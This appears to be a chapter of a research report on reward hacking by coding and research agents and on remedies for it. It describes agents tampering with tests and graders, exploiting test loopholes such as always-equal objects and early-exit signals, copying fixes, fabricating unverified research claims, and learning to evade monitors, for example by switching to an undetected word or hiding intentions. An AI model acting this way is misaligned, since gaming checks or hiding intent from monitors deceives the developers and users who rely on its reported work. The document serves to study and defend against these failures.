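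## Can better checks tie the score to the quality?

A developer who catches agents gaming a score can repair the check, but the repair works only if honest work then becomes the easiest way to score. In the earlier example of four programming tasks, honest solutions took 1, 2, 4 and 5 units of effort and gaming took 3, so the agent gamed the last two. If the developer blocks that trick and the next-easiest one takes 3.5 units, the agent will game the same two tasks another way. If the next-easiest trick takes 6 units, the agent will solve all four tasks honestly.

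*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between a score that rewards the wrong thing and an environment that lets an agent bypass the task. The first requires developers to change what they reward, and the second requires them to fix the bug or enforce a rule they had taken for granted.

### Hidden, fresh and protected tests

An agent can't write special cases for tests it has no information about, and hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* almost eliminated gaming. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar contrast from METR, in which OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4 per cent of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another. This may be because o3 could see the scoring program only in the first set.

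Some tricks work on tests the agent has never seen. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming-contest problems and showed it only the problem statements. They left three weaknesses in the tests used for training. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test run early with a signal that means success, or add a settings file that changes how the tests run. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86 per cent, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 of training and then fell to 12 per cent.

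Developers could also generate new tests for every attempt. For sorting, a program can produce thousands of random lists with their correct answers, which makes memorised answers useless. But a solution could still pass by returning an object that compares equal to everything. New tests also need a reliable source of correct answers, which most repository tasks lack. The language models in *SWEPatchTest* rarely wrote adequate tests.

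Write protection stops an agent from editing or deleting the tests, and it reduced honest performance only slightly in *ImpossibleBench*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter version that takes only the agent's patch and tests it in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's workspace can't carry over. But the patch can still special-case visible tests or contain a harmful settings file.

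In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. An automated review then checked the agent's attempts for shortcuts. The table shows six of the seven behaviours the review tracked.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
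| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The pass rate for all attempts was 60.0 per cent, so tampering was no longer associated with passing, but retrieving the solution was. The low pass rates don't show that tampering had stopped working, because agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing. The last row is more worrying because training on passing attempts would reinforce a shortcut that the repairs had missed.

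### What agents do when one route closes

Beigi and colleagues tested whether repairing some of a test's weaknesses shifts gaming to the others. At about step 180 of training, when the model was gaming 40 per cent of its attempts, they made several copies and continued training each under a different test. For three of them, they repaired two of the test's three weaknesses, leaving a different one open each time. Sixty steps later, these copies were exploiting the remaining weakness in 49 to 61 per cent of attempts, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of their gaming. Total gaming was therefore above 50 per cent in all three, up from 40 per cent before the repairs.

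Another copy continued training with the complete tests. Its gaming rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent in 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, while honest solutions recovered. This is the clearest case in which better tests made honest work easier than gaming. However, Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests both as the reward and to detect gaming, so their results would not show any trick that passed those tests.

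The complete tests also did not remove the model's ability to game weak ones. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers brought back the weak ones, and gaming reached 25 per cent within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who strengthens the tests therefore can't safely relax them once the model behaves well.

Benchmark repairs can fail in the same way. Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI repaired three tasks and reran agents on them. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had copied the fix from the project's history. After the researchers deleted that part of the history, new attempts solved the task without copying the fix. In a task about reconstructing a robot from its parts, three models had downloaded the same description from different sites, so the researchers blocked all internet access rather than individual addresses. No agent reached the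 description again, but only one new attempt, by Claude Fable 5, passed.

The remaining repair failed at first. It blocked the command an agent had used to read a withheld test, and the command no longer worked when repeated. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, two models made four new attempts each. None of these attempts accessed the test, and one passed honestly. Checking a repair therefore requires new attempts as well as a replay of the known exploit, because the replay can't reveal other routes to the same information.

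Developers can also look for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a separate agent that searched the training environments for ways to cheat. It found many that had not appeared in training, and the developers kept making repairs until it could find no more. Luo and colleagues cite another project in which one agent looked for exploits, another repaired the tests, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-chip code, the attacks' success rate fell from 62 per cent to zero. A more capable model may still find exploits that the attacking agent missed.

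### Cheating agents or weak graders?

A false pass doesn't always mean the agent exploited a loophole. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of models with five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect a real solution to the intended task. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if there is evidence of a way to bypass the evaluation or misrepresent the work, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

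In one violation, a task revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code computed from an image. The agent invented a constant that happened to produce a code starting with the same six characters, and used it. In another task, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading instructions required an existing one. The grader still gave full credit, so the pass was unearned, but nothing suggested deliberate gaming. Restricting the agent's access would not help in either case. The developer has to stop revealing part of the answer in the first task and check that the tests are in the required file in the second.

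To classify the runs, a program first looked for signs such as access to the project's history. A language model then judged each run, a second model challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. That is encouraging, but the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed were probably the hardest to judge.

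The table gives the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation, among the tasks that the compared models had passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the late drop came from agents no longer copying solutions from project histories. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this kind fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra had no violations of any kind on SWE-bench Pro, so it did not switch to another form of cheating there. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison, but this explains little of the drop, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 66.7 per cent on the 36 tasks in Fable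 5.1's row.

These rates don't show that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used existing runs, which may have differed in their access to histories and the internet, so some of the improvement may come from better-protected environments.

### Graders that read the agent's actions

A test suite checks only the finished code, but a monitor can check the commands, files and web pages that led to it. The Qwen Team trained a model with a monitor that looked for known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix online, and reduced the reward when it found one. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

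The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is clean if the monitor found no shortcut, and the last column gives the sum of clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

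On average, clean passes rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent and flagged passes fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent. But the ordinary score fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse.

The improvement is large, but the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts afterwards. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect, solutions using it would have counted as clean passes. Ruling this out would require an independent audit, like the one by Luo and colleagues.

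*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. In one experiment, a model answered questions about objects and could earn extra reward on some of them by adding words such as "actually", "exactly" or "indeed". The monitor recognised all of the words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised what the monitor detected, the model learned to use "indeed" every time, so its gaming continued undetected. Similarly, OpenAI's coding agent learned to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

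The same paper tries an alternative that gives the model no incentive to hide its gaming. The method directs what the model learns from gaming into a separate set of weights and deletes them after training. In coding tasks, gaming fell from up to 38 per cent of attempts to nearly zero.

### Adding quality to the reward

Stopping an agent from gaming tests won't improve a quality the tests don't measure. Developers can reward that quality separately, as Yao and colleagues did when they rewarded both passing tests and a clean security report. But the agent may learn to satisfy the new measure without improving the quality.

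The Qwen Team met this problem with web pages, which can run without errors and still look terrible. Their first judge was a language model that was given the source code and screenshots and used a checklist of about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. Training depends on scores for individual answers, so a judge that ranks models well may still give poor guidance. Models trained with such judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

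The team then built a judge that uses the page. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a program carries them out in a browser, and another model grades the code and recordings of the result. Extra code doesn't raise the score if a button still doesn't work. Training with this judge produced higher test scores without the growth in length. When the team used it to select the best of four answers for further training, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The judge can still miss faults that the planned actions don't trigger.

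For everyday programming, the team used feedback from engineers at its own company. A language model labelled 535,737 exchanges according to whether the engineer's next message accepted or rejected the work. Of the messages after the opening requests, 20.0 per cent were negative and 3.5 per cent positive, because satisfied people usually move on to their next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. Engineers' feedback can identify confusing code that passes every test, but not bugs that nobody has noticed.

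For very long tasks, the team had an agent inspect the finished program against its specification. Training on examples this agent selected worked better than training on a random sample of the same size. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. Beigi and colleagues' experiments support this conclusion for tests with known gaps, but they don't show that every check will eventually fail.

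### Letting the agent report a faulty task

All of these remedies make gaming harder or less rewarding. An agent facing a test that no correct program can pass also needs an honest alternative. In *ImpossibleBench*, two OpenAI models gamed tests much less when they had the option to stop and ask for help. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested this idea more systematically on eight models from five developers.

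She used nine difficult programming-contest problems whose graders rejected some correct answers or relied on wrong data. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, which gave 360 attempts per condition. In some conditions, the agent had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, and in some it had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests and hard-coding answers. A separate condition added only a short instruction against gaming to the prompt.

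| Condition | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Short instruction only | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

The tool and policy together cut violations by 78 per cent, and the share of problems solved did not fall (50.6 per cent without them and 52.5 per cent with them). Of the 154 reports that agents made with the tool, 153 identified the real fault, and the agent also gamed the tests in only two cases.

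Gomez counted an attempt as a violation if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed a test file, even if its solution was correct. The four conditions other than the short instruction had 193 violations, and in 70 of these the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. Some of those agents may have been repairing a faulty test. They still broke the rule, and a user would want to know about the change, but the code worked.

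The remedy also failed for two Gemini models, which accounted for all the violations that remained with both measures and gamed about 21 per cent of their attempts. Either measure alone made one of them game more often. The overall rates don't represent models in general, because Gomez excluded six others that had gamed too rarely in a first trial.

The results also cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice that came with it. The agents' instructions said that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Agents could have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers under any condition, but seldom did. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of all 1,800 attempts, but in their final answers in only 12 per cent.

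Gomez changed only the agents' instructions and tools, but notes that OpenAI has proposed rewarding such reports during training. That could create a new way to game the score. Suppose a pass earns 1 and any report earns 0.3. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task expects 0.2 from trying and 0.3 from reporting, so it will learn to declare difficult tasks faulty. Suppose instead that only confirmed reports earn the 0.3, which requires a grader that can tell a faulty task from a hard one. If one difficult task in ten is faulty, reporting every difficult task earns an average of 0.03 per task, so trying is better.

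### Making research claims depend on evidence

For research agents, the equivalent of a hidden test is a check that the claimed experiment took place. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks, such as training an image model, with instructions to reflect on and criticise its work. The agent claimed success on all eight, but a program could verify none of the claims.

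Chen then added two gates. Before each experiment, three reviewing agents had to approve a list of the evidence it would produce. Afterwards, a program looked up the experiment in a log and accepted the claim only if the run had finished and left the required files. With both gates, the program verified seven of the eight tasks, and the reviewers blocked the other before it ran because its list contained placeholders. The eight tasks took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without the gates.

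The contrast between zero and seven exaggerates the effect on honesty. Logging was optional in the first condition, so an agent that did the work but didn't record it also counted as making a false claim. Chen ran each task only once per condition. In a third condition, with only the later gate, Chen counts two tasks as false claims, but the gate had blocked both. The earlier gate therefore mostly prevented wasted runs.

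One of those two tasks shows that when an agent helps write its own standard of evidence, it can lower the standard instead of doing more work. The agent promised eight measurements and recorded five, so it failed. With both gates, it passed after reducing its promise to five.

*ResearchLoop* (2026) found a much smaller effect on 16 tasks that involved writing an analysis from supplied files. Removing its evidence gate raised the paper's UR rate (lower is better) by 5.41 percentage points. The gate seemed to help more on complex tasks. The agent also made fewer claims under the full procedure, which is an easy way to avoid unsupported ones.

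A gate that only checks that files exist would miss most of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, in which a real number came from the wrong experiment. The checklist in *RIDAR* (2026) goes further, with checks that each number is the quantity its label describes and comes from the right data and run, that words such as "all" and "verified" don't go beyond the records, and that unfavourable results appear in the conclusions. *AutoResearch* (2026) accepts or rejects a result, positive or negative, according to whether the evidence supports it.

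Accepting negative results changes the agent's incentives as well as its options. In the earlier example, where a convincing paper scored 6 and an honest failure report scored 2, a reviewer had to detect two-thirds of fabrications to remove the advantage of fabricating. If the honest report scores 4, detecting one-third is enough. But if it scores too high, the agent will have little reason to make experiments work.

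Few research systems have an independent check of this kind. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that could run the whole cycle from hypothesis to result and back. Seven only re-ran experiments mechanically, and one claimed a check that had no outside confirmation. The ninth, the only one with an externally validated check, was built before language-model agents existed.

### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

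Economists have two answers that don't require a better check. The first is to reward the measured part of the work less, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example the best bonus is zero. Shrinking a language model's reward, however, may not weaken the incentive. The training rule described earlier divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation, so halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Developers can instead weaken the incentive by training for fewer steps or by penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

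Such penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of one to reduce reward hacking in several settings, including their traffic simulator. Stopping early would also have helped in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where the model passed the complete tests four times as often near step 100 as later. But the decline didn't show in the score on the weak tests. To know when to stop, a developer needs a better measure, even if it is expensive. Expert reviews of a hundred programs at each saved stage might be enough.

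Holmstrom and Milgrom's other answer is to give easily measured work to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else on roughly fixed pay. For code, one model could learn to pass tests while a second, which never trains on tests, reorganises the result. The second model would keep the habits of writing readable code that training on tests can erode. But the work may not divide neatly, since the first model's choices determine how much there is to reorganise. The agents in Hagatulah and colleagues' study also most often broke the programs that most needed reorganising.

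The training experiments by Yao and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues and the Qwen Team don't test this idea, because each team trained a single model to do the whole job. A fair trial would give the same amount of computation to a single model and to a pair that splits the job, then measure how long programmers take to change the code from each.
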